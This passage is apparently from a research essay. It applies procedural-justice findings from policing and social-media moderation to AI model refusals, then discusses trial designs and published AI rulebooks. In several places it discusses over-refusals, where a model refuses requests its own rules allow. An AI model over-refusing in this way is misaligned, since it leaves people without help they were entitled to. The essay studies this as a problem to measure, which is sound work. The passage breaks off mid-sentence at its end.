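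The notice also increased newcomers' participation by 70 per cent on average, which can leave moderators with more comments to remove even though a smaller share break the rules. Suppose 100 newcomers would have posted one comment each without the notice, and 47 or 48 of those comments would have broken a rule. With the notice, 170 newcomers would post one comment each, and about 66 of their comments would break a rule.

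Matias attributes the effect partly to how people behaved and partly to who chose to join in. Neither explanation involves fair treatment by an authority, because the newcomers saw the notice before anyone had judged them. The experiment shows that visible rules increase compliance. It doesn't test whether people comply more when they think a process is fair, although publicising the rules is also consistent with procedural justice.

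Removing content can improve later behaviour on its own. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* reports a study of 412 million Facebook comments that used a regression discontinuity design, which compares nearly identical cases on either side of a cut-off. When Facebook's automated system deleted a comment, the commenter broke the rules less afterwards. The study did not measure perceived fairness, so commenters may have learned what the rules prohibited or simply wanted to avoid another deletion. A company therefore cannot attribute good behaviour after removals to the fairness of its procedures unless it compares those procedures with others.

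The largest recent study, *Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026), analysed 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit from 2021 to 2025, affecting 9.3 million users. It compared removals announced by bots, by named moderators, and by shared "modteam" accounts that hide which moderator acted. Bots were associated with the highest compliance and the least self-censorship. Modteam accounts were associated with the most self-censorship, which may mean that people find an anonymous institution more off-putting than an obvious machine.

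"Compliance" has an unusual meaning here, though. Zhou and colleagues give each user a probability of self-censoring, based on an unusually steep drop in posting, and a probability of resisting, based on how often moderators sanction them again. They then calculate:

P(compliance) = (1 − P(self-censorship)) × (1 − P(resistance))

Most users never have another post removed, whether a bot or a modteam account announced the first removal, so the second bracket is close to 1 for nearly everyone. The differences in compliance must then come mostly from the first bracket, meaning that people are more likely to carry on posting after a removal by a bot than after one by a modteam account. That matters to a company that wants to keep its users, but it doesn't show that they accept the rule. Bots may also handle more of the trivial violations, such as a missing tag in a title, which would give people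 less reason to stop posting.

Their results on wording are more tentative. Longer explanations and addressing the user directly were associated with less resistance after routine violations. Both could backfire after serious violations, where appeals to the community's good did better. The researchers tested 480 combinations of wording and circumstance, and 33 remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

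### Judging who decides

Whether Twitter's rule-breakers agreed with the decision predicted almost nothing about their later behavior. Agreement appears far more important in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, 2022), a study of bystanders. The researchers recruited 93 American Facebook users through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant saw four moderation decisions on real posts involving possible hate speech, misinformation or incitement to violence. The researchers chose posts that an earlier group of users had disagreed about. They randomly assigned whether each post had stayed up or come down, and whether the participant would read that a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users had made the decision.

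Participants rated legitimacy on five questions, which were combined into a scale with a 20-point range. Scores were about 7.4 points higher when participants strongly agreed with the decision than when they strongly disagreed. The largest difference between deciders was 1.8 points, with the expert panel scoring above the algorithm. The panel also scored 1.7 points above the jury, which surprised Pan and colleagues because they had expected the jury to benefit from its democratic character. Agreement alone explained 27 per cent of the variation in legitimacy.

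They also checked whether the effect of disagreeing with a decision depended on who or what made it. Brockner and Wiesenfeld found, in workplaces and elsewhere, that people react less negatively to a bad outcome when the process is fair. If that held here, disagreement should have reduced the perceived legitimacy of the expert panel less than that of the algorithm. The estimates showed no such pattern, but with 93 participants they are too imprecise to rule out a modest effect.

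Participants' views of the algorithm are particularly relevant to AI models. When Pan and colleagues asked participants to compare the four deciders, 51 per cent picked the algorithm as the most impartial, far more than picked any other. Yet 34 per cent picked it as the least trustworthy, often because they thought it could not understand context. People can evidently believe that software applies a rule evenly and still not want it to make the decisions.

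### Why the two results differ

These studies found that process mattered more on Twitter and outcome mattered more on Facebook. Both results could be right, because the studies measured very different things.

| | Katsaros and colleagues | Pan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who answered | People whose own tweet broke a rule | Bystanders judging other people's posts |
| The decision | Always against the respondent | Randomly for or against removal |
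| Meaning of "process" | Respect, explanation, voice and consistency | Who made the decision |
| What they rated | Fairness of the process | Legitimacy of the decider |
| Stronger predictor | Process (0.52 against 0.35) | Agreement (7.4 points against 1.8) |

The most important difference is that Pan and colleagues varied "process" only through a short description of who had decided. Participants received no explanation, had no chance to object and experienced neither polite nor rude treatment, so the experiment leaves out most of what Tyler means by procedural justice. It shows that changing who decides does little to win over people who dislike a decision. A platform could still gain something by treating people better, whoever decides.

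One of the five legitimacy questions on Facebook probably also inflated the effect of agreement. It asked whether participants were satisfied with how the decider had handled this decision, and someone who wanted the post left up is unlikely to be satisfied when it is removed. But this can't fully explain the effect, because Pan and colleagues got consistent results when they analysed each of the five questions separately.

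In the Twitter survey, the overlap went the other way, because users who say that Twitter treated them with respect, considered their view and treats everyone the same have almost said that its process was fair. The survey also asked seven questions about process but only one about agreement. Random error weakens correlations, and an average of seven answers contains less of it than a single answer.

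Process can appear to matter more than outcome simply because it was measured more reliably. For example, assume that attitudes to process and to outcome each have a true correlation of .60 with perceived fairness. If 90 per cent of the variation in the seven-question average for process is genuine, but only 60 per cent of the variation in the single answer about outcome is, the observed correlations will be about .57 and .46 (.60 multiplied by the square roots of .9 and .6). These reliabilities are invented, and the published coefficients come from a model that includes both predictors at once, but unequal reliability could explain at least part of a gap like the one between 0.52 and 0.35.

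A larger follow-up avoided part of the problem by keeping disagreement constant. In *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) surveyed 3,000 Americans in the summer of 2023 about panels that would decide whether online content was harmfully misleading. They told all participants to suppose that they disagreed with the panel's decision, reasoning that legitimacy only matters when people dislike the result.

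Under that condition, the choice of decider made a clear difference. On a seven-point scale, experts in the relevant subject scored 4.17 and a three-person jury drawn from a representative pool of the public scored about 3.4. A computer algorithm scored about 3.0, only slightly above a coin flip at 2.8. (Participants were rating "a computer algorithm" in the abstract, so today's conversational models might do better.)

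With 30 members, a test of basic news knowledge and a chance to discuss the content, the representative jury matched the experts' legitimacy rating, at 4.21. Expanding it to 3,000 members did not raise its rating. Republicans rated the best lay juries above the best expert panels, while Democrats did the reverse, so a company that relies on experts alone will probably persuade one side more than the other. Martel and colleagues leave for future research whether more legitimate panels lead people to follow the rules, and their participants never saw an actual decision.

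### Warnings and bans

The severity of a sanction also affects how fair people think it is. In *Content Moderation Justice and Fairness on Social Media*, Cai, Patel and colleagues (2024) showed 200 American users of Reddit or Twitter invented posts that a moderator had removed. Half the participants saw illegal content, such as a call to blow up protest marches, and half saw racist or sexist posts that were legal. The moderator always cited the rule, then either warned the user or banned them permanently. The researchers call the warning restorative and the ban retributive, although restorative justice normally means bringing the offender and the people harmed together to repair the damage, which a warning does not do.

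Participants rated the fairness of the moderator's decision from 1 to 5. Each group saw two warnings and two bans, and the averages for each pair come to:

| | Warning | Permanent ban |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal content | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Legal but offensive content | 4.2 | 3.7 |

People rated a warning as equally fair whether or not the content was illegal, but rated a ban as much fairer when it was. Cai and colleagues conclude that platforms need both kinds of sanction and should match them to the type of violation. Each scenario had a removal, a stated rule and a moderator, so the procedure barely changed, while the offence and the penalty did. So when people call a ban unfair, they may mean that it is too harsh, which a more polite notice or a clearer explanation would not fix.

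The comparison is rough because each scenario used a different post. One illegal example was an apparent offer of drugs, which some participants may have thought less serious than a bomb threat. Each judgement also rests on a single question, and participants were judging strangers, so their own accounts were not at risk.

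## What a refusal asks of users, and how to test for acceptance

A police officer's order to move a car works only if the driver moves it, but a model's refusal takes effect without the user's cooperation. If the model declines to write the blockade flyer, the tenant doesn't get the flyer, whatever the tenant thinks of the rule. Anyone who applies the policing term "compliance" to AI models therefore has to explain what is left for users to comply with.

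A refusal stops one model from giving one answer. The rule behind it is meant to keep people from blocking public buildings, and whether it does so depends partly on what the tenant does next. Five things remain up to the user:

- accepting the decision, by dropping the request or taking the alternative on offer
- describing the purpose and context of a request honestly
- not trying to get round the rule
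- not taking the request to a less restricted model
- reporting refusals that look like mistakes

Voluntary compliance with content rules consists of these five things and doesn't require agreement. A tenant can report the refusal as a mistake and still respect it in the meantime, just as a driver can stop for an officer and complain afterwards.

### What users do after a refusal

Most users who continue a conversation after a refusal keep pursuing the request. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied public logs of conversations with 15 models, most of them released in 2023 and 2024, and had another model classify the 3,046 messages users sent immediately after a refusal. In 58 per cent of the non-empty messages, users retried or rephrased the request, and in another 20 per cent they tried to manipulate the model into answering. After requests the model had answered, only 6.5 per cent of messages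 were attempts at manipulation. The logs come from two research-oriented services that attract enthusiasts and testers, so ordinary customers may well be less persistent.

The 58 per cent is hard to interpret because it includes people who repeat a request word for word, but would also include a tenant who explains that the protesters will stand beside the entrance, not in front of it. A provider should want that explanation. It should also want users to persist after an over-refusal, when it refuses something its own rules allow.

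Users' explanations of their purpose help only if they can change the model's answer and are usually true. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) tested models on the same queries with no stated motive, with a benign motive and with a malicious one. Some of its queries look harmless until the user reveals a bad purpose, and 440 others look harmful but become harmless in context. A model can rarely verify a user's stated purpose. If many people lie, the provider has a reason to make its models ignore stated purposes, and honest users then lose the only form of voice they have in the conversation.

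Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy AI*, analysed Reddit discussions of seven chatbots and found that users switched back and forth between models, mainly to cope with unreliable answers. One user praised a model from the French company Mistral as "very uncensored". None of these studies followed a refused request from one company's model to another's, so how often this happens is unknown.

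Few users seem to report mistaken refusals. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) looked for feedback in people's follow-up messages and found that they tend to comment more on poor answers than on refusals. Reporting can also seem pointless. Users of three of the chatbots in the Reddit discussions said their feedback and support emails had gone unanswered.

### Five conditions for transfer

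Whether fair treatment encourages these behaviours depends on how closely a refusal resembles the encounters researchers have studied. Five conditions seem to matter most. The table entries are rough judgements about typical cases.

| | Police stop | Post removal | Refusal | Account ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated contact | Rare for most people, frequent for some | Occasional, and the account continues | Possibly several times a day | One decision that ends the contact |
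| Shared identity | Often the same city or country | Sometimes an online community | Little beyond being a customer | Little, and the ban removes it |
| Ease of exit | None during the stop | Possible, but followers stay behind | Very easy | Forced, with the loss of saved work |
| Human decision-maker | Yes, in person | Sometimes, usually out of sight | No | Sometimes |
| Awareness that a rule was applied | Usually | Often | Often unclear | Usually, but perhaps not which rule |

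Repeated contact is the only measure on which refusals do well. Police have a minute or two in a single traffic stop to change someone's opinion, whereas a provider may refuse the same person dozens of times a year, and small impressions could add up to a better or worse opinion of the provider.

The most worrying gap for Lind and Tyler's group-value model is that users may not share an identity with the AI provider. MacCoun cites two studies from 1998, one of American workers and supervisors and one of Japanese and Western English teachers in Japan. In both, fair treatment mattered more in conflicts within a group, and a favourable outcome mattered more in conflicts between groups. A tenant who sees the provider as a distant company may care mainly about getting the flyer.

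Of the conditions, ease of exit has the best direct evidence. A model's output is partly random, so the same model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev used this as a natural experiment, comparing how often users sent another message after a refusal and after an answer. The data allowed precise estimates for 13 combinations of a model and a set of conversations. A refusal reduced the share of users who continued by between 3 and 17 percentage points in seven of them and had no distinguishable effect in the other six.

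Comparing refused and answered users directly would have exaggerated the loss, because people who send risky prompts tend to stop sooner whatever the model does. For one model, Koala-13b, refused users were 21 points less likely to continue, but the gap shrank to 3 points after adjustment for what they had asked. The loss also depends on who is asking. For the same version of GPT-4o, it was 7.6 points in a sample of general traffic and 2.9 in a sample of riskier prompts. All of these figures measure whether users continued a conversation, and some who stopped may have come back the next day.

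The lack of a human decision-maker is less of a worry, because Reddit users responded equally well to explanations from bots and from people. Whether users know that a rule was applied could be a serious problem, though, because a message such as "I'm unable to answer that question" could mean either that a rule forbids an answer (a policy refusal) or that the system doesn't know the answer (an uncertainty refusal).

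Together, the conditions suggest that fair process will influence how people respond to refusals less than how they respond to police stops. An account ban is closer to the cases the theory was built for, because it is a serious decision about a person and the person notices it. But a ban also ends the relationship, so the provider cannot see whether the person's behaviour improves.

### What logs show and what needs a survey

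A provider's logs cover everything that users do on its own service, but they leave a gap for each of the five behaviours.

| Behaviour | Visible in logs | Needs a survey or another source |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting the decision | Whether the user asks again | Whether they accepted it or just gave up |
| Giving honest context | What the user said | Whether it was true |
| Not getting round the rule | Attempts that the provider detects | Attempts that it misses |
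| Not moving to another model | That the user went quiet | Where they went, and why |
| Reporting errors | Reports, and how many were right | Errors that nobody reported |

Silence after a refusal is therefore ambiguous. The tenant may have accepted the rule, gone to another company or lost interest in the protest. Continued use is also ambiguous, since users often follow a refusal by asking again for the same thing.

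A researcher who reads logs one conversation at a time would also miss users who open a new chat and try again after a refusal. In *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026) traced how people revise their prompts for stories in WildChat, one of the collections that Kireyev used. In 94 per cent of cases where they could link a prompt to an earlier version, the earlier version was in a different conversation. The figure is higher because they looked for rewritten prompts and not for follow-up requests within a chat, and most of the rewriting had nothing to do with refusals.

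Even counting refusals takes some care. Of the GPT-4o mini conversations in general traffic that Kireyev's main classifier marked as refusals, the second classifier marked 82 per cent as answers. Much of this disagreement is probably due to partial refusals, such as the reply to the tenant, which declines the blockade flyer but offers a rally flyer. Researchers need to decide how to treat such replies before they look at any results.

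A satisfaction score cannot fill these gaps. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people correct and false answers, and showed most of them refusals as well. Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, then false ones, then refusals, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. These refusals expressed uncertainty rather than enforcing a policy, but the result shows that satisfaction can mislead, since a provider that tried to maximise it would train its model to make up answers when it didn't know them. People can also dislike a policy refusal and still think the provider had the right to make it.

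Surveys should ask directly whether the provider has the right to make the rule, and should put that question to people who did not get what they wanted. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which all 181 participants faced policy decisions that went against their stated preferences. Those who explored a display of other people's experiences and views rated the decisions as more legitimate. A study of refusals could follow this model by surveying only refused users and asking separately whether they were satisfied, whether they agreed with the decision, whether the provider may make such a rule, and whether they would keep to it if they could easily get round it.

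### A trial of fairer refusals

Kireyev points out that randomised experiments on refusals raise an ethical problem, because testing a looser policy means answering risky requests that the model would otherwise decline. A trial of process avoids this problem because the model refuses the same requests in every group, and only the treatment of the user differs.

A provider could randomly assign users to one of two groups at their first policy refusal. One group would get the ordinary message, and the other would get the reason for the decision and a real chance to have it reconsidered. The main outcome would be whether the user tries to get round the same rule in the next 90 days, as judged by reviewers who do not know the user's group. A third group could get information about the rule but no chance to object. This would help separate the effect of learning the rule from that of feeling fairly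 treated, which the Facebook experiment with educational material could not do.

The number of users needed in each group is approximately:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the share who try to get round the rule after the ordinary message and p₂ is the share after the fairer one. Setting z₁ to 1.96 gives a 5 per cent risk of finding a difference when there is none. Setting z₂ to 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance (the test's power) of detecting a difference of the assumed size if it exists.

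For want of a baseline from AI models, take the 22 per cent of surveyed Twitter users who broke a rule again, and suppose that fairer treatment cuts this by a tenth, to 19.8 per cent. Then:

n = 7.84 × (0.1716 + 0.1588) ÷ 0.022² ≈ 5,350

The two main groups would need about 10,700 users between them, which is easy for a large provider and very hard for anyone else.

A fall of 2.2 points may be optimistic. The required sample grows with the inverse square of the difference, so detecting a fall half as large takes about 21,800 users per group. The earlier evidence suggests an even smaller fall. Suppose the new message raises perceived fairness by 0.18 standard deviations, as much as the Queensland script raised drivers' satisfaction, and the Twitter coefficient of −0.07 between fair process and reoffending is entirely causal. The expected fall is then 0.18 × 0.07 × 0.414, or about half a percentage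 point, where 0.414 is the standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome at 22 per cent. Detecting that would take nearly 100,000 users per group.

Attitudes are much easier to study than conduct. Detecting a difference of 0.18 standard deviations in perceived legitimacy would take about 480 completed surveys per group, or some 14,000 invitations at the Twitter survey's completion rate. This probably partly explains why research on procedural justice covers attitudes so much more than conduct.

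The formula also assumes one observation per user. A provider that randomised individual refusals, or treated each one as a separate observation, would overstate its precision, because a few heavy users can dominate the data. In Kireyev's most extreme case, accounting for repeat users made the standard error 6.55 times as large, which is equivalent to dividing the sample size by about 43.

Users who leave cause a worse problem. If a fifth of each group left for unrelated reasons, the provider could recruit about 6,690 per group and end up with 5,350. But people may leave because of how the provider treated them, and then a larger sample doesn't help. Suppose each group has 1,000 users, 220 of whom would try to get round the rule if they stayed. If the ordinary message annoys 44 of those 220 into leaving and the fairer message only 22, the logs record 176 attempts in the first group and 198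 in the second. The fairer message then appears to encourage evasion, although it hasn't changed anyone's willingness to respect the rule.

Analysing only the users who stayed would not fix this. The provider should analyse all users in their assigned groups, report departures as a separate outcome, and survey a sample of those who left. It can also recalculate the result under extreme assumptions. In this example, counting every departure as an attempt gives 220 in both groups, which correctly shows no difference.

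### Fair treatment and bad rules

If such a trial succeeds, users who get the fairer message stop pressing for what the rule forbids. That is good when the rule is sensible, but it also gives the provider an easy way to stop people from objecting to a bad rule.

Critics of procedural justice research call this the problem of "false consciousness", a Marxist term for the way institutions keep people from seeing their real situation. MacCoun traces the worry to Ronald Cohen, who argued in 1985 that employers could offer workers limited participation to win their loyalty, even though the two sides' interests still conflicted. In 1993 Dennis Fox described a "legitimacy trap", in which psychologists assume that authorities should have more legitimacy so that people will comply more. MacCoun also recalls an insurance executive who asked him and a colleague how to make meetings between customers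 and claims adjusters more formal, hoping that fewer customers would contest their claims.

The most telling evidence comes from a 1990 experiment by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley. Students did a work simulation in which the experimenter set their workload. Some had no say. Others gave their views on a tentative workload, and the experimenter moved it towards what they wanted. A third group learned that the decision was final, gave their views anyway, and heard the experimenter repeat it. Students who spoke before the decision rated the process as fairest. But those who spoke after it still rated the process as fairer than those who had no say did, and felt they had more control.

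A feedback box under a refusal could work the same way even if nobody reads what users type into it. The students knew that their comments would change nothing, but users of an AI model usually don't know whether theirs will, which makes it easier for a provider to mislead them.

One reply is that people are not so easily fooled. The students distinguished real voice from empty voice, even though they gave some credit to both. Inexperience does not seem to explain people's preference for fair procedures either, because MacCoun reports that lawyers judge procedures by much the same features as their clients do. Fair treatment is therefore less likely to work only on people who don't understand the system. The deference it produces may still be undeserved, since experienced people can also give too much weight to courtesy.

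Another reply is to require procedures with real power. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) applies Tyler's account to AI and argues that a second look at a decision contributes to legitimacy only if it is "more than theatrical" and reviewers can get the information they need. This is convincing as a claim about when an authority deserves acceptance, but if it is read as a claim about what people believe, it conflicts with the workload experiment, where theatre worked fairly well. A provider therefore cannot treat a rise in perceived legitimacy as proof that its review process is real.

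A provider that gives up on fair treatment will not necessarily write better rules, and it may enforce the same ones more rudely. But a reassuring message may stop users from complaining as well as from evading the rules, and complaints are useful because they can reveal that a rule is wrong. The fall in appeals after Facebook's educational material might therefore have been good or bad.

To tell these apart, independent reviewers can classify a sample of refused requests as correct refusals or over-refusals before the trial starts. A sound process should reduce attempts to get round the rule after correct refusals. After over-refusals, more users should report the mistake, and more should end up with the help they were entitled to. If the new message makes users give up equally in both cases, they are deferring regardless of whether the refusal was right. This check covers only mistakes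 in applying a rule, so someone still has to judge the rule itself on its merits.

Police research has compared perceived fairness with actual fairness. In *Procedural Justice in Police Action* (Worden and McLean, 2017), trained observers coded recordings of 411 police encounters in Schenectady, New York, involving people who had also answered a survey about their treatment. A companion chapter, *Citizens' Subjective Experience and Police Action*, reports that officers' behaviour had only modest effects on how fair people thought it was. Fair conduct raised ratings only slightly, while unfair conduct lowered them more. So an authority can treat people more fairly without improving public opinion much, and opinion can also improve for unrelated reasons.

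A provider could do the same with refusals more easily, since it already has the full text. Reviewers would check whether the stated reason actually caused the refusal, whether relevant context could have changed the decision, and whether anyone read the user's objection. They would then compare the results with the same users' survey answers. If users rate the process highly even though it fails these checks, that could be a sign of the kind of manipulation MacCoun describes. Low ratings for a process that passes would suggest that the provider is explaining itself badly.

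MacCoun suggests another test: telling people in advance how a procedure affects outcomes and seeing how they respond. A provider could tell a random group of users what proportion of objections change a decision. If their ratings are well below those of uninformed users, the higher ratings depended partly on a mistaken belief about the effect of objecting. Similar ratings would be harder to interpret, because the students in the workload experiment knew that their views would change nothing and still gave the process some credit because they had been asked.

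## Writing the rules: public input and publication

At the large AI companies, employees decide whether a model should decline a request like the blockade flyer. Some companies consult outsiders before settling a rule, and many publish at least part of their rules. Both practices matter for procedural justice, because people have a voice only if they can speak before a rule is settled, and they need to know the rule to judge neutrality.

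### Who drafts

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes how the company writes the Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave. Anyone at OpenAI can comment on it or propose a change, and dozens of employees have contributed text. A broad group from different departments approves the final version. Outsiders can send feedback and publish criticism but have no part in the approval.

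OpenAI has a good reason for writing detailed rules. If the only rule were "be helpful and safe", people would have nothing specific to debate about what a model should refuse, and that decision would be left to the model. Written rules also make it harder for the company to change its policy without admitting it.

In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) named three goals behind the rules: to empower users and developers, to prevent serious harm, and to protect the company from legal and reputational damage. Admitting the third goal is honest, but it could weaken people's trust in OpenAI's motives. A tenant who reads it may suspect that the refusal protects the company more than visitors to the housing office.

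Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its equivalent document a constitution. Its employees wrote the version published in January 2026, with the philosopher Amanda Askell as the main author, and took comments from outside experts and from earlier Claude models. According to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, Microsoft published its own rulebook in September 2026. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) point out in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that there is still little independent guidance on how to write such documents.

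When OpenAI released its latest Model Spec on 29 October 2026, it asked the public where they disagreed. Their comments may influence the next version, but this one is already in force. Publishing a draft for comment before the rules took effect would probably earn OpenAI more goodwill, judging by the 1990 workload experiment.

### Asking the public

The best-known attempt to let outsiders write the rules is Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic ran in 2023 with a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project. About 1,000 American adults contributed 1,127 statements proposing principles for a chatbot and cast more than 38,000 votes on one another's proposals. They used software that finds statements with support across groups that otherwise disagree. The researchers turned the most widely supported statements into a constitution, then trained one model on it and another on Anthropic's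 own principles.

The two sets of principles overlapped by about half, and the public's version put more weight on impartiality and accessibility. The model trained on the public's version showed less social bias on a standard test and did about as well on language and mathematics. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

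Also in 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to develop methods for democratic input, and said at the outset that the results would not bind it. One of the teams, from the Meaning Alignment Institute, asked 500 Americans about the values behind their views on three divisive questions, then had them judge which values were wiser. Some 89 per cent thought the final result was fair, even if their own value was not judged the wisest. This comes close to measuring whether people accept a result that went against them, but it covers only people who took part in the process.

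OpenAI then tried the method on its own rules. For *Collective alignment* (2025), it surveyed over 1,000 people around the world, compared their views with the Model Spec, found broad agreement, and changed some of the rules where people disagreed. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, reports 80 per cent agreement and new guidance on political content. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* credit the exercise with several improvements to the Spec in September 2025.

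The sample is large enough to estimate an overall average but too small for reliable estimates by country. LLMBase reports that the participants came from more than 50 countries, or about 20 people per country. If 80 per cent of a random sample of 20 agree, the margin of error is roughly 18 percentage points. Most people in one country could therefore reject a rule without the results showing it. Agreement with the rules also does not show that people accept OpenAI's right to make them.

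The experiment by Fulay and colleagues measured acceptance more directly. It studied what political scientists call "losers' consent", which is acceptance by people who did not get the outcome they wanted, and every decision went against the participants. All participants voted on policies about work, such as a $30 minimum wage, rather than on AI rules. Before the vote, a random half gave an AI interviewer a 45-minute account of their lives and opinions. A separately chosen random half saw a display of the interviewees' predicted positions and could listen to them describe their experiences.

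Among people who had not been interviewed, the display raised trust in the decision by 0.71 standard deviations. It raised willingness to abide by the decision by about half as much (0.34), though the evidence was weaker (p = .06). The interview made people feel more heard (0.51) but had little effect on most other measures. It also seems to have reduced the benefit of the display, which raised trust by an estimated 0.18 (0.71 − 0.53) among people who had been interviewed. Fulay and colleagues suggest that people who had put more into the process were more resentful when they lost. If so, a provider that consults its users at length and then overrules them may gain very little.

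The researchers partly staged the display. They chose which profiles each person saw so that the crowd would match a decision fixed in advance. Supporters of a policy saw a mostly opposed crowd, and opponents saw a mostly favourable one. This is a reasonable way to study how people react to losing, and it kept the conditions comparable. But it means that trust rose in response to a selected crowd, which a provider could also arrange.

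None of these four projects measured acceptance among people who had not taken part. Collective Constitutional AI tested the model's answers. The Meaning Alignment Institute and OpenAI questioned their own participants, and everyone in the losers' consent experiment had at least voted. Yet almost none of an AI model's users take part in any consultation about it. The most hopeful evidence is that the display worked best for people who had only voted. This suggests that non-participants might respond to hearing why others wanted a rule, even without being interviewed at length themselves. A provider could test this cheaply by publishing participants' reasons beside the rules and showing them to a random group of users.

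### What a refused user can look up

Four kinds of published document could help the tenant make sense of the refusal.

| Document | What the tenant could learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Whether the request meets a fixed limit or a default that users can change | Filters, finer internal distinctions, instructions from an app's developer |
| Anthropic's constitution | Which harms and benefits Claude should weigh | How they balanced out in this case, and more specific guidelines |
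| Usage policies | What users may not do, and so what could cost them the account | How the provider detects violations |
| Published system prompts | The standing instructions in the provider's own app | Training, filters, and instructions in other companies' apps |

If the tenant were using one of OpenAI's models, they would start with the Model Spec. Its core is a "chain of command" that ranks instructions from OpenAI above those from developers (companies that build apps on the model), and those from developers above the user's. Nobody but OpenAI can override a small set of hard rules, mostly against catastrophic risks, physical harm and lawbreaking. All other rules are defaults, including the one against abuse, so a user who asks the model for insults can have them.

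The October 2026 version keeps this structure but groups the guidance under five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need good judgement for situations their instructions don't address. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old and found them similar in substance, although the description of the hard rules now puts more emphasis on breaking the law and exposing private information.

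The tenant would therefore find a probable ground for the refusal, since blocking an entrance is often illegal, but might not find a rule about public buildings. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little help with hard cases. That is a serious weakness for refused users, who are more likely to look up the rule for a hard case, such as a flyer for a crowded rally on a narrow pavement, than for a fairly clear one, such as a blockade flyer.

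OpenAI hopes that people will be able to point to the text when a model surprises them, and tell whether the behaviour is a bug or intended. This works only in part. Suppose the tenant finds nothing in the Spec that would justify refusing the rally flyer. The model may have made a mistake, or its training may lag behind the text, since OpenAI usually writes the Spec up to three months ahead of its models. But the refusal might also come from a filter, from an internal distinction that OpenAI left out, or from the developer of the app. OpenAI is open about most of these gaps, and describes the Spec as covering the model and not the whole product. The tenant still cannot tell which one applies. (Chan, in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, wants developers to report how closely their models follow the published text.)

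Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution. Anthropic lists a few absolute prohibitions, such as help with biological weapons, and otherwise asks Claude to weigh the possible harm of an answer against its value. The tenant could learn a lot from the constitution about why Claude might hesitate, but would find it harder to predict Claude's decision or show that it was wrong. Rules seem better for neutrality, because two people can check whether the same clause was applied to both of them, but reasons may build more trust. No study has compared how the two kinds of document affect users who have been refused.

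Usage policies apply to people rather than models. They set out what customers may not use the service for, and providers usually rely on them when banning accounts. They may explain a refusal poorly, because a model can decline requests that the policies allow and fulfill requests that they prohibit.

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions given to a model before the user's first message. Anthropic publishes the prompts for its own Claude apps, and xAI has published those for its model Grok. Published prompts can reveal restrictions that appear in no other document. But if the tenant reaches the model through a housing charity's app, the charity's instructions matter too, and the charity need not publish them. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* explains that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories for both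 the system prompt and a list of topics the model should refuse, though these go into reports for the regulator.

### How changes reach users

OpenAI announces changes to the Spec on a release-notes page and keeps the versions and a change log online. It said in an earlier release that it would no longer write a blog post for every update. The release notes list five updates between September 2025 and October 2026. A determined reader can find out what changed, which is not possible with most companies' terms of service. However, a user who was refused before an update is unlikely to hear that the same request would now be accepted.

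Users also get less warning about rules than about products. OpenAI gave 90 days' notice before retiring its o3 model from ChatGPT and 30 days' notice before retiring GPT-4.5, but it lists Spec updates in the notes as changes it has already made. This is sometimes justified, since advance notice of a new limit on dangerous requests would encourage people to make them before the limit took effect. That reason doesn't seem to apply to most of the edits.

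Changes to the system behind the rules are even harder to follow. In October 2025, OpenAI described moving conversations that show signs of acute distress from the model the user selected to a different one. ChatGPT would name the new model if the user asked. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened the time one model spent reasoning before it answered, and accidentally did the same to a setting meant for the longest reasoning. It corrected and disclosed the error on 4 February, 25 days later. The error affected the quality of answers, but users could also fail to notice a faulty change to a filter.

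People can also get different models under one name. On the day of the October 2026 Spec update, OpenAI changed GPT-6 in ChatGPT to make it more concise and less flattering. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, a copy of the company's notices, shows that the change covered free users, while paying users on two of the plans kept the old version until they reached their message limit. If two tenants compare answers and find that only one got help, they may conclude that the provider favours one of them, when they were using different versions. Including the model and rules versions in each refusal would make the comparison fairer and take the provider very little effort.

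### Whether good procedure can replace authorisation

The legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that a company could make and publish its rules well and still lack legitimacy, because nobody authorised it to rule.

Abiri starts from social media. Platforms gave far more people the means to publish and organise, so they performed well by ordinary measures, but the public still came to question why a handful of companies should control speech. The companies responded by imitating public institutions. They wrote law-like rules, offered appeals and, in Meta's case, set up a court-like Oversight Board. In Abiri's view, these steps can justify how a company moderates content but not its power to do so. Rory Van Loo, another legal scholar, made the related point in 2016 that corporations can adopt fair procedures for disputes with customers, but their authority still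 does not come from the consent of the governed.

Abiri thinks that AI providers are repeating the pattern with constitutions and safety rules, and proposes three principles for avoiding it:

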